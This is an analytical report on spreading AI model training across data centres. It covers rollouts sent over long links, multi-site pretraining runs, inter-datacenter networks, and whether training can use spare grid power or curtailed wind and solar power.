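Fireworks AI, a company that rents out computing for rollouts, usually sends only the difference between one version of a model and the next, called a delta, from which the receiver reconstructs the new version exactly. In an example from the company's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*, a full copy takes 1,024 GiB, while the average delta takes 20.3 GiB. Even with occasional full copies, this method reduces the data sent over 50 updates by about 94%.

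The deltas are small because of rounding. The trainer commonly keeps parameters as 32-bit numbers, while the rollout chips use 16-bit copies. For a parameter near 0.02, neighbouring values in BF16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate of 0.000001, each update moves a parameter by about that amount, so only about one parameter in 120 would cross to the next 16-bit value. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1–3% of parameters changed per update in several models, including one with 72 billion parameters, which agrees fairly well with this rough calculation. The saving would shrink if developers used much higher learning rates.

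### INTELLECT-2: rollouts over the internet

Prime Intellect showed that reinforcement learning could run over ordinary internet connections. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), one central cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated by contributors' machines around the world. Sending all 62 gigabytes of parameters to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second.

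In the main experiment, the contributors then needed about 29 minutes to return enough checked answers, and each round of training took about 21 minutes. The lag was therefore (29 + 14) / 21, or about two updates, which the team had planned for, and the trainer was almost never idle.

The contributors did about four times as much computation as the trainer, partly because the team discarded groups of answers with no advantage and kept generating until the batch was full. This added rollouts but no training.

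The model improved only modestly. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 and its coding score from 66.1 to 67.8, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run therefore supports the claim that the network was fast enough more strongly than the claim that rollouts generated at many sites train a model as well as rollouts generated at one.

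### Larger models in 2026

Cursor's engineers applied the same division of labour to a model over 30 times larger. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), they started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and specialised it for programming. The reinforcement learning job used AI chips in three regions and ran the coding environments on ordinary processors in four. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model's weights, a few gigabytes of data, to shared cloud storage. Rollout clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them independently, with no direct connection to the trainer.

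Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 47.3 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from further pretraining before the reinforcement learning. Still, the result shows that a strong model can improve a lot in training that uses rollouts from two continents.

Ruan and colleagues say Cursor spread the job across regions because no single region could have hosted all of it. Cursor's engineers give broader reasons, including availability, resistance to failures and the ability to expand each part separately. Several rollout and environment services failed during the run without stopping the trainer. Composer 2 is therefore good evidence that distance is manageable, but it only weakly supports the idea that a lack of power or space forced Cursor to spread out.

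Other companies now offer or use similar systems. In *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*, Baseten claims that deltas for large models such as GLM-5.3 reach clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, with a six-second pause in generation. Baseten and Fireworks AI both sell this service, so neither is a neutral source. Ye and colleagues at ByteDance, which uses its system in production, cut waiting time for rollout chips in a second data centre by up to 19-fold. Machines there can copy parameters from one another, so the system avoids sending the same parameters repeatedly over the slow link.

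The most direct comparison with a single site used much smaller models. Ruan and colleagues trained models with 4–14 billion parameters across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal single-data-centre setup, and they report no loss of accuracy.

### How much of the computation could move?

Public data on the share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning is poor. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the evidence on scaling reinforcement learning "thin". One of the clearest figures comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which says that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold and used more computation after pretraining than on pretraining the base model. The later stages therefore took over half of the total.

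*Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, Creeta's secondary account of Cursor's launch graphic, puts the share at about 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. That figure includes Cursor's own further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Cursor also specialises in improving a base model that another company pretrained, so a developer that builds its own frontier model probably spends a larger share on pretraining.

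The same shift seems to be happening at the frontier. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI, all of it built on GPT-4o, to reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. But SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so reinforcement learning's share could fall again.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a run that divides its FLOP equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

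Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into rollouts, in which the model generates answers. Generating text is slow because the chips spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. Asynchronous training also has to process each answer again with the newer model. Ye and colleagues cite cases in which rollouts took more than 90% of training time. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect assigned 44 machines (73%) to rollouts and 16 to training.

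### When old answers harm learning

An old answer misleads the trainer when the current model would have been unlikely to give it. For each token, the trainer can compare the two models' probabilities:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{current}}}{p_{\text{rollout}}}$$

If the older model chose a token with 40% probability and the current one gives it 10%, the ratio $r$ is 0.25. Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens whose ratio fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. They also discarded any rollout written by more than eight versions of the model. Such filters protect the model but waste the computation used to generate the discarded rollouts.

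Researchers disagree about how much lag is safe. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a lag of up to four updates did no harm, but they tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with short answers. Ruan and colleagues say a lag of several updates reduces quality, and limit it to one. When Senghaas and colleagues tested a lag of eight, rewards collapsed under one training algorithm, GSPO, which they did not adopt. The safe limit therefore seems to depend partly on the algorithm, and no published test has established it for a frontier model.

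Some developers still avoid lag for part of their training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one asynchronous stage of reinforcement learning and one synchronous stage. In a synchronous stage, rollout chips would sit idle during every transfer, so a slow link would waste much of their time unless the deltas were small.

Prime Intellect had already trained a model over the internet, yet it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips with a network running at 400 gigabits per second. Bandwidth did not obviously rule out using the internet again. At INTELLECT-2's 590 megabits per second, sending 212 gigabytes would have taken 48 minutes, about the time of two updates and well within the limit of eight. The choice suggests that a single cluster is more convenient when a developer can get one.

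### How much smaller could the main site be?

If a 4 GW reinforcement learning job divided its machines between training and rollouts as INTELLECT-3 did, the trainer's site would need about 1.1 GW, less than Colossus 2 already draws. A 10 GW job would need about 2.7 GW there, roughly what Microsoft plans for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028. The other 7.3 GW could be spread across many sites with no special fibre between them. These figures are extrapolated from a job with only 480 chips, but longer and harder tasks would probably require an even larger share of the machines for rollouts.

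Pretraining limits the benefit of spreading reinforcement learning across sites. A developer that pretrains on 4 GW at one campus needs that campus even if its rollouts later run elsewhere, and it can use the same chips for reinforcement learning afterwards. Developers can keep their largest campus smaller only if they put most of their additional computation into reinforcement learning or split pretraining as well. Cursor's next model follows the older pattern of pretraining at a large campus. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company and SpaceXAI are using Colossus 2 to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation.

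## What has been trained across separate buildings, regions and continents?

Google and Meta have pretrained frontier models across several data centre buildings. Documented runs across sites 1,000 km or more apart have been much smaller. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of single-site speed, but it used only 3,072 chips, a fifth as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2026 Core Automation, an AI company, reported training a model of roughly 32 billion parameters across two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. Microsoft has linked two very large sites in different regions, but it doesn't name any model trained across them in its accounts of the link.

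The table lists the runs roughly in order of distance. Every figure in it comes from the company that did the training.

| Model | Distance | Link | Chips | Measured efficiency | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (first version) | Several sites, distance unstated | – | Groups of 4,096 | – | Google |
| Muse Wonder | Buildings of the Prometheus cluster in Ohio | Petabits per second | – | Over 85% goodput in pretraining | Meta |
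| GPT-4.5 | Several clusters, distance unstated | – | – | – | OpenAI |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | 21 ms round trip, bandwidth unstated | 3,072 | Over 96% of single-site speed | NVIDIA |
| 12-billion-parameter test model | Four American regions | 2–5 Gbps | – | Steps about as long as at one site | Google |
| Mixture-of-experts model, roughly 32 billion parameters | About 14,500 km | 25 Gbps | – | – | Core Automation |

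### Gemini

Google trained the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who is quoted in Lockwood's notes on supercomputing. Google arranged its TPU v4 chips in groups of 4,096, called superpods, each with a shared optical switch. Every superpod held one copy of the model, and the copies synchronised within and between data centres. Tensor parallelism, which needs constant communication, could therefore stay inside a superpod, while data parallelism ran over the links between superpods.

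The distance between the sites is less clear. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a SemiAnalysis report, agree that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. They also describe how Google's largest campuses are clustered, with three sites about 15 miles from one another around Council Bluffs and Omaha, a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska, and another three near Columbus, Ohio. Light crosses 50 miles of fibre in about 0.4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a training step of a second or more. The locations of these campuses show what distances were available to Google, but not which ones it used for Gemini.

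Patel and colleagues forecast that Google would be able to carry out gigawatt-scale training runs across several campuses in 2025. No known multi-campus run has come near that scale.

### Meta's Prometheus cluster

Meta at first tried to keep its chips close together. According to Converge Digest, it emptied five neighbouring data centres that were already in use, dug new trenches for fibre and designed robots to move the racks. This gave it enough power and cooling in one place for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. The cluster would need about 190 MW if it used as much power per chip as xAI's first Colossus cluster.

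Meta's Prometheus cluster is several times larger. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in multiple buildings at New Albany, Ohio. The buildings include traditional data centres, buildings designed for AI, and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Meta used the first phase, now complete, to train its Muse models, including its frontier model Muse Wonder. It plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips.

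Each building has its own network, and a layer of large switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, connects these networks. Its capacity can reach 16–48 Pbps between a pair of regions, equivalent to 20,000–60,000 ports of 800 Gbps. Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs only 6 Pbps per link, so the bandwidth is achievable. However, Meta doesn't give the distances between the paired regions, so its figures don't show that anyone has built such a link over the 209 km between neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's design.

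Even so, the chips can't all use the links between buildings at full speed. Typically, they could send about 4.5 times as much data as their building's connection to the aggregation layer can carry, a ratio engineers call oversubscription. If every chip with an 800 Gbps port sent data at once, each would get about 178 Gbps. At that rate, a 16 Pbps link could serve 90,000 chips, and a 48 Pbps link 270,000.

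This limit matters less if most traffic stays local. An oversubscription of 4.5 to 1 lets about 22% of the maximum possible traffic leave the building, about twice the 11.3% that leaves in Meta's usual arrangement. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because training traffic comes in bursts, but the difference may explain why the design works.

Long cables also require switches with more memory. When a switch is about to overflow, it signals the sender to pause, but data already in the fibre keeps arriving. On a 100 km link, the signal takes half a millisecond to reach the sender, and the last data sent before the pause takes another half a millisecond to arrive. At 800 Gbps, the switch must store about 100 megabytes for each port during that millisecond. Meta uses switches with large memories for the long links and keeps them close to the simpler switches in each building.

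Meta connects the large switches in one of two ways, depending on the size of the site and the fibre available. In a planar layout, each switch links to one counterpart in the other region, which is easier to manage but concentrates the damage if a switch fails. In a spread layout, each switch links to several counterparts, so traffic has more routes around a failure.

### What does 85% goodput mean?

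Lee and colleagues report over 85% goodput for Muse Wonder's pretraining and over 90% for its reinforcement learning. These figures are evidence that a frontier developer can keep a very large job running on a cluster of this kind. They do not measure how much goodput was lost to distance, because chip and software failures also lower goodput, and Lee and colleagues give no figure for the same run inside one building.

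The runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, summed across all the chips. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 28 minutes. Later fixes raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, but a job on a million chips would still stop roughly every three minutes.

When Google simulated Decoupled DiLoCo, it assumed one failure per chip per year, or one every 8,760 chip-hours. That is more than five times Meta's rate of interruptions. The two measures differ somewhat, since a broken chip need not always stop a job, but Meta's experience suggests that independent learners would save less time than Google's simulation implied. Meta's reliability also requires spare hardware. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, an article on a German trade site, reports that eight of the 72 chips in each tightly connected group are reserves, ready to replace any that fail.

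The distance the Muse runs covered is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues place the cluster in New Albany, but Hardwareluxx reports that the aggregation network connects some buildings more than 100 km apart. A run that used those buildings would count as multi-site training. The first phase may not have included the most distant buildings, so it is safest to treat the goodput figures as evidence about training within a campus or metropolitan area.

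### GPT-4.5

According to Lockwood, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, in one of the largest known training runs. But the clusters could be on the same campus, so the run may not have crossed regions.

Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper on stabilising the power that large training jobs draw. The paper describes jobs that fill most of a data centre, or even "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This does not settle the matter either, because a single interconnected grid can include places as far apart as Wisconsin and Georgia.

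A later remark by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, suggests that GPT-4.5 was trained in a single region. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, he says that developers need to be able to train across regions but "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. OpenAI had trained its models on Microsoft's systems for years, and GPT-4.5 had come out several months before he spoke, so he would probably have known if it had needed several regions.

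### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

NVIDIA has published the best measurement of full synchronisation between regions; Google's run across four regions used DiLoCo instead. In 2025 NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, first in one Oracle data centre in Chicago and then across that site and another in Ashburn, Virginia. Both setups used 3,072 chips, split equally between the two sites in the second. At the first Colossus cluster's power per chip, that many chips would have drawn only about 5 MW.

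The sites synchronised their gradients in three stages:

1. Within each data centre, the chips add up their gradients, so that each chip ends up with the local total for one slice.
2. The chips exchange these slices with the other data centre and complete the sums.
3. Within each data centre, the chips share the completed slices with one another.

This keeps most of the adding up of gradients inside the data centres, so the chips do not each have to send a whole gradient over the long link. NVIDIA also split the exchange into small chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing. Each site kept a full copy of the optimiser's running records, so these did not have to cross the link either.

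The chips reached 51% of their peak speed at one site and 49% at two sites joined by 1,000 km of fibre, so a run that took 100 days at one site would take about 104 days at two. Slow hardware can evidently delay training much more than that distance does. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run in which individual chips gradually slowed down and held up the others until the whole job ran a quarter slower.

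The measured round trip took 21 milliseconds. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre and back, so an indirect cable route, delay in the equipment, or both must have added the rest. Patel and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts would be hard to overcome in synchronous training. NVIDIA's result suggests this was too pessimistic, at least when each step lasts several seconds.

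Step length limits how far the result extends. NVIDIA does not publish the batch size or the link's bandwidth, but a rough calculation can show how they relate. The table assumes H100 chips running at 51% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a 16-bit gradient of about 5.4 terabits. The last column gives the bandwidth needed for the gradient exchange to finish during the backward pass.

| Chips | Batch (tokens) | Step | 21 ms as a share of the step | Bandwidth needed |
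|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 million | 5.3 s | 0.4% | 1.5 Tbps |
| 100,000 | 4 million | 0.16 s | 13% | 50 Tbps |
| 100,000 | 60 million | 2.4 s | 0.9% | 3.4 Tbps |

With 3,072 chips, the delay was probably too small to matter. It would be a much bigger problem for a developer using 100,000 chips and a small batch, because each step would finish sooner but the signal would take just as long to travel between sites. A batch of 60 million tokens, similar to DeepSeek-V3's, would make the delay manageable again. NVIDIA's result is therefore encouraging only for frontier runs that can use large batches.

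The test measured only speed, but full synchronisation should leave the model's quality unchanged. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the chips and networks that such training uses. The company does not say how long the run lasted, so the test provides little evidence about whether such a link would stay reliable for months.

### Has Microsoft trained a model across its Fairwater sites?

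Microsoft has connected two sites large enough for a frontier run. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* (2025) that a dedicated optical network linked it to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, about the same distance as in NVIDIA's test.

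The network uses 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fibre across the United States. The cables themselves are shorter than that, because network companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. One link in Epoch AI's 10 GW design has about 240 strands, and a single cable with that many strands between Atlanta and Wisconsin would contain about 168,000 miles of fibre.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 Tbps, according to Lockwood. If all of that were available between two sites, they could exchange the 16-bit gradient of a one-trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds. Microsoft says it designed the sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For a model with 100 trillion, the exchange would take four seconds. That would work only if each training step lasted at least four seconds and the exchange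 overlapped with computation.

Microsoft's reason for spreading training across sites is the availability of land and power. Russinovich says that training now requires "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". His colleague Alistair Speirs describes the system as a network of sites working on one job. Microsoft's two accounts describe the network's purpose, but they don't name a model that trained across both sites or give the number of chips used or the speed lost.

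Microsoft had also not finished both sites when it made the announcement. In June 2026, WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that Microsoft had finished its first data centre in Wisconsin. The Russian trade report *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, from ServerNews, says that the site was running with hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips and was connected to the one in Georgia. A run using both sites' full capacity could therefore hardly have begun before mid-2026. Such a run may have happened since, but these reports provide no evidence of one.

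Epoch AI's latest estimates put Microsoft's two sites at about 1 GW of computing equipment combined, less than its largest rival has at Colossus 2 alone. Linking them could help Microsoft match that campus before the Wisconsin expansion is complete.

### Core Automation's run between continents

Core Automation's two sites were about 14,500 km apart, nearly three-quarters of the greatest distance between two points on Earth. Light would need at least 145 milliseconds for the round trip, about seven times the delay in NVIDIA's test, but the 25 Gbps bandwidth is the tighter constraint.

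At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model is 512 gigabits, so one full exchange would take about 20 seconds. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits would cut this to about five seconds. If the chips synchronised at every step, they would still spend much of their time waiting unless the steps were very long. With Streaming DiLoCo's 24 fragments and 4-bit numbers, each fragment would be 5.3 gigabits and take about a fifth of a second to send, so a link of this size is ample for low-communication training.

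The claim about the model's quality comes from Core Automation itself. Even if the model is good, that would not show that training at two distant sites did not reduce its quality. To show that, the company would need to compare it with a model trained at one site on the same data with the same amount of computation. Even then, benchmark scores might be too coarse to reveal a moderate loss of quality. The model is also small by frontier standards, with about a twentieth of the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.

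Cursor also ran reinforcement learning across continents, but its distant sites only generated rollouts, whereas both of Core Automation's sites took part in training the model itself. Volunteer projects have also pretrained models over the public internet.

### Networks for sale

Equipment makers expect more companies to want such links. They call the technology "scale-across" networking, to distinguish it from "scale-up" networks within a rack and "scale-out" networks within a data centre. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) promotes its Spectrum-XGS product for training programmes that outgrow one data centre. Lockwood found that NVIDIA had also proposed supporting links between data centres in NCCL, the software library its chips use to exchange data. Lockwood took this as a strong sign that training across data centres was becoming mainstream.

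Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies developing similar systems. Google's version, Virgo, is meant to make a whole campus work as one computer. Marvell plans to link data centres thousands of kilometres apart. In *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, Shilov (2026) reported in June that customers would receive samples of Marvell's new interconnects later in the year.

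In July 2026 DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had joined two clusters of H200 chips, 52 miles apart, for WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing. The link carries 111.2 Tbps with a guaranteed latency of 0.9 milliseconds. DriveNets calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind. The companies tested it by comparing the performance of two racks at one site with that of two racks at different sites. This test is useful, but two racks put far less strain on the network than thousands of chips synchronising at once. DriveNets did not name any model trained on the combined cluster in its announcement.

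These products are better evidence of expected demand than of current practice. A fast link between data centres is also useful for moving training data, running reinforcement learning and shifting work to wherever chips are free. Microsoft says its network serves these purposes as well as pretraining. A company can therefore justify buying such a link even if it doesn't plan to split a pretraining run between sites.

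### Why are the long-distance runs so small?

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that synchronous training at a single site was "reaching a breaking point". They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses, and that OpenAI and Microsoft intended to run giant training jobs across the country. Two years later, networks for such jobs exist, but none of the frontier pretraining runs described here is known to have extended beyond a single metropolitan area.

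Developers have mostly been able to avoid the trouble of a second site because campuses have grown faster than the largest known runs. This lack of need is a more convincing explanation than the delay over long distances, since NVIDIA lost less than 4% of its training speed over 1,000 km. Russinovich's remark that nobody had yet reached the necessary scale fits this explanation, as does Meta's choice to clear out five neighbouring data centres for one cluster.

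Secrecy could account for part of the gap. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4.5's training used several clusters but did not say where they were, and a developer that had pretrained a model across regions would have little reason to publish the details. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta now plans to spread its AI systems over regions hundreds of kilometres apart. None of the published runs combines such distances with 100,000 chips or more. At that scale, training steps are shorter, interruptions are more frequent and a slow site leaves far more hardware idle.

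## Can training use surplus power?

Training can make good use of the grid's spare capacity, but the wind and solar output that the grid cannot absorb is too intermittent for expensive chips. The American grid has room for roughly 76 GW of new demand if the new customers give up 0.25% of their electricity, the equivalent of 22 full hours a year. At 2025 prices, a developer who buys new chips to run on free surplus wind and solar power needs that power about 85% of the time, because idle chips cost far more than free power saves. In one small experiment with this kind of supply, three sites did only about 40% of the work they could have done by running continuously.

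### Capacity built for the peak

A grid must have enough equipment to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Engineers measure this with the load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) calculated the load factor for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the American grid. The load factors ranged from 43% to 61% and averaged 53%.

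Norris and colleagues then estimated how much constant new demand each region could add without exceeding the peak it already prepares for:

1. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024. The 22 regions account for 95% of American peak demand.
2. They took each region's highest summer demand and highest winter demand in those years as seasonal ceilings.
3. They added the same number of megawatts to every hour and counted the energy above the ceiling. The new customers would have to give up this energy.
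4. They adjusted the addition until the energy given up, averaged over the nine years, equalled a chosen share of what the new customers could use.

For a new load of $L$ megawatts, that share is

$$\frac{\sum_h \max(0,\; D_h + L - P_h)}{8760\, L}$$

where $D_h$ is the existing demand in hour $h$, $P_h$ the ceiling for the season, and 8,760 the number of hours in a year.

| Energy given up | New demand | Equivalent full hours a year | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
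|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Epoch AI describes the first row as throttling chips for 22 hours a year, which would be the total if every cut were a complete shutdown. The new customers would have to reduce their demand in 85 hours a year, by about a quarter on average, and could keep at least half their power in 73 of those hours. The cuts would last 1.7 hours on average, so there would be roughly 50 a year.

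At the 0.25% level, two regions could each take a 10 GW cluster. PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, has room for 13.3 GW, and MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, has room for 11.6 GW. California has room for only 4.2 GW.

The season of the cuts also differs between regions. At the 1% level, Norris and colleagues found that 92% of California's cuts fell in winter, while 92% of cuts in the area served by the utility Arizona Public Service fell in summer. A developer with a site in each would rarely have to cut both at once.

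### How reliable is the 76 GW estimate?

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate, not an accurate measure of how much demand the grid could add. The most serious omission is the transmission network, because a region's total demand can stay below its record while the lines to one new campus overload. The calculation also leaves out how long power plants take to start, stop or change their output.

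The seasonal ceilings may also overstate the capacity available in mild months. The method applies the summer ceiling to April, May, September and October, and the winter ceiling to March and November, but operators often shut power plants for maintenance in those months. Peak demand is also becoming a poorer guide to the risk of a shortage, because the riskiest hours can move away from the peak as wind and solar provide more of the supply.

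Some assumptions make the estimate too low. The ceilings are set at the highest demand that occurred, but operators keep reserve plants to meet demand above that level. Norris and colleagues also assume that new customers always want full power, which overstates the cuts for any customer whose demand varies.

Competition for this capacity may matter more to AI developers than these technical points. Norris and colleagues quote a forecast that data centres will add as much as 65 GW of demand by 2029, which would use most of the national total of 76 GW. Factories, electric cars and electric heating will need some of it too. A single 10 GW training cluster would take about 13% of that total.

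### The 23 gas plants

Epoch AI used a simpler method to estimate spare capacity for its 10 GW design. It listed large gas plants and multiplied each one's maximum output by the share of that output it did not produce in 2024. Of the 23 plants it chose, Rock Springs in Maryland has the most spare capacity, at 779 MW. The plant runs during peaks in local demand and produces only 2% of what it could in a year.

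The coordinates in the list show that some of these plants are close together. Two in Monroe, Georgia, are about 300 metres apart and have a combined 846 MW to spare. Two in Sayreville, New Jersey, are about a kilometre apart and have a combined 895 MW. A developer that treated each pair as one site could use the same capacity with 21 sites instead of 23.

A yearly average shows little about when the capacity is free. A plant that runs at full power for half the year has the same average as one that always runs at half power, but only the second could supply a data centre all year. If Rock Springs ran at full power whenever it was on, it would have nothing to spare for about 175 hours a year. The list also leaves almost no margin, because the 23 averages add up to 10,031 MW and the cluster needs 10,000 MW.

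Epoch AI uses the plants as a proxy for the power available in their areas, and it doubts that these particular plants could supply that much. A plant built to run a few days a year may lack the gas supply or the pollution permit to run all year. The hourly estimates are better evidence that the power exists. Most of the 23 plants are in the areas of PJM, MISO and Southern Company, a utility group in the Southeast. Norris and colleagues estimate that these three areas have a combined 31 GW of room at the 0.25% level, three times what the design needs.

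### Can a training run cut back on request?

The cuts would cost a developer little. Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster has about 51,000 racks at $3 million each. If the developer writes them off over five years, the racks cost about $3.5 million an hour, so losing 22 full hours of computing a year costs $77 million. The developer may also get power much sooner by agreeing to the cuts. The slowest and most expensive grid upgrades are usually those that let a new customer draw full power in the worst conditions, and a customer who can cut back may be able to postpone or avoid them. Starting a month earlier would gain 730 hours of computing, about what 33 years of cuts would take away.

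A training run spread over several regions can handle a cut in power more easily than a run on one campus. The developer can give the affected site a smaller share of each batch or, with Decoupled DiLoCo, let it drop out and rejoin later. With 23 equal sites, reducing the computing at one of them by a quarter would reduce the cluster's total by about 1%.

A developer can also keep training through a cut in grid power by using batteries or on-site generators. Norris and colleagues count these as ways of cutting back, since the grid benefits whenever a customer draws less from it. At a 400 MW site, a battery would have to supply about 175 megawatt-hours (MWh) to cover a cut of average depth and length, and much more to cover the deepest cuts. In 2025, xAI's first Colossus cluster took electricity from the grid outside peak hours and used its own generators at the peak, according to Epoch AI.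 This is the clearest case of a frontier training site using firm surplus power, though it relied on those generators rather than on slowing the chips.

Norris and colleagues list several operators that have reduced computing itself. Google has postponed non-urgent work during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In Texas, cryptocurrency miners have registered more than 750 MW of demand that the grid operator can turn down. One miner cut its load by up to 95% and, in one month, earned more from being paid to reduce its demand than from mining Bitcoin. In early 2025, a startup called Emerald AI was developing software to let AI data centres do the same while protecting their users' most important jobs.

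These examples show that large computing loads can respond to a grid operator, but none is a frontier training run. AI developers also have less reason to stop than miners do. For each megawatt-hour that an AI rack doesn't use, its owner saves perhaps $60 on electricity but loses about $350 worth of hardware time. Developers would probably accept power cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection, but much less readily for a payment near the ordinary price of power.

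A large load that switches off abruptly can upset the local voltage, so a cluster must reduce its power gradually and predictably. Existing contracts also limit how often a grid operator can interrupt a customer's power. Two Californian utilities cap interruptions at 180 hours a year or ten events a month. The 85 hours that Norris and colleagues calculate fit within the annual limit. But if all 50 interruptions fell in one three-month season, there would be about 17 a month, well over the monthly limit.

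### How often must free power be available?

The economics are very different if power is unavailable for much of the day. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $3 million, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $600,000 a year over five years. With cooling and other overheads, it draws 196 kilowatts, or 1,717 MWh a year, which costs about $103,000 at an assumed price of $60 per MWh. Free electricity would save less than 15% of the combined cost of the rack and its power.

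If the free power is available for a fraction $a$ of the year, the rack does only that fraction of the work, but the hardware costs as much as before. With $K$ for the yearly cost of hardware and $E$ for the yearly cost of electricity, free intermittent power and paid constant power are equally good when

$$\frac{K}{a} = K + E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{K}{K+E} = \frac{600}{703} \approx 85\%$$

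Below 85%, the developer is better off paying for constant power. The threshold would fall to 78% if electricity cost $100 per MWh, or to 74% if the rack cost half as much. Including the cost of the building raises the threshold to 87%. At Epoch AI's estimate of $9 million per megawatt, each rack needs about $1.76 million worth of data centre, which adds $118,000 a year when written off over an assumed 15 years.

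Older chips can tolerate more idle time because they are worth less. The table gives the thresholds for a rack that draws 196 kilowatts. It assumes that new chips keep doing 1.34 times as much work per watt each year, the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured, and that the price of older chips falls until computing on them with paid power costs the same as computing on new ones. The last column adds the cost of a new building and lowers the price of the old chips to match.

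| Age of chips | Work per unit of power | Hardware cost per year | Threshold, building already exists | Threshold, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | $600,000 | 85% | 87% |
| 2 years | 56% | $288,000 | 74% | 77% |
| 4 years | 31% | $115,000 | 53% | 60% |
| 6 years | 17% | $18,000 | 15% | 83% |

Six-year-old chips barely earn enough to cover their electricity, so a company that already has them in a suitable building could gain by running them on free power for a few hours a day. But they do too little work to pay for a new building. With a new building, the threshold is lowest, at about 53%, for chips about four and a half years old. A developer who wants to use intermittent power therefore needs cheap buildings as well as cheap chips.

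These thresholds assume that supply and demand for computing are in balance. In a shortage, old chips keep more of their value, and leaving them idle costs more. Idle time also delays training. With power for half of each day, a 100-day run takes 200 days unless the developer buys twice as many chips.

### Wind and solar power that would go to waste

Grid operators order wind and solar farms to reduce their output when supply exceeds demand or power lines are full. This is called generator curtailment, and it is the opposite of customers cutting their power use at peak demand. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that California curtailed 3.4 million MWh in 2024, 29% more than the year before.

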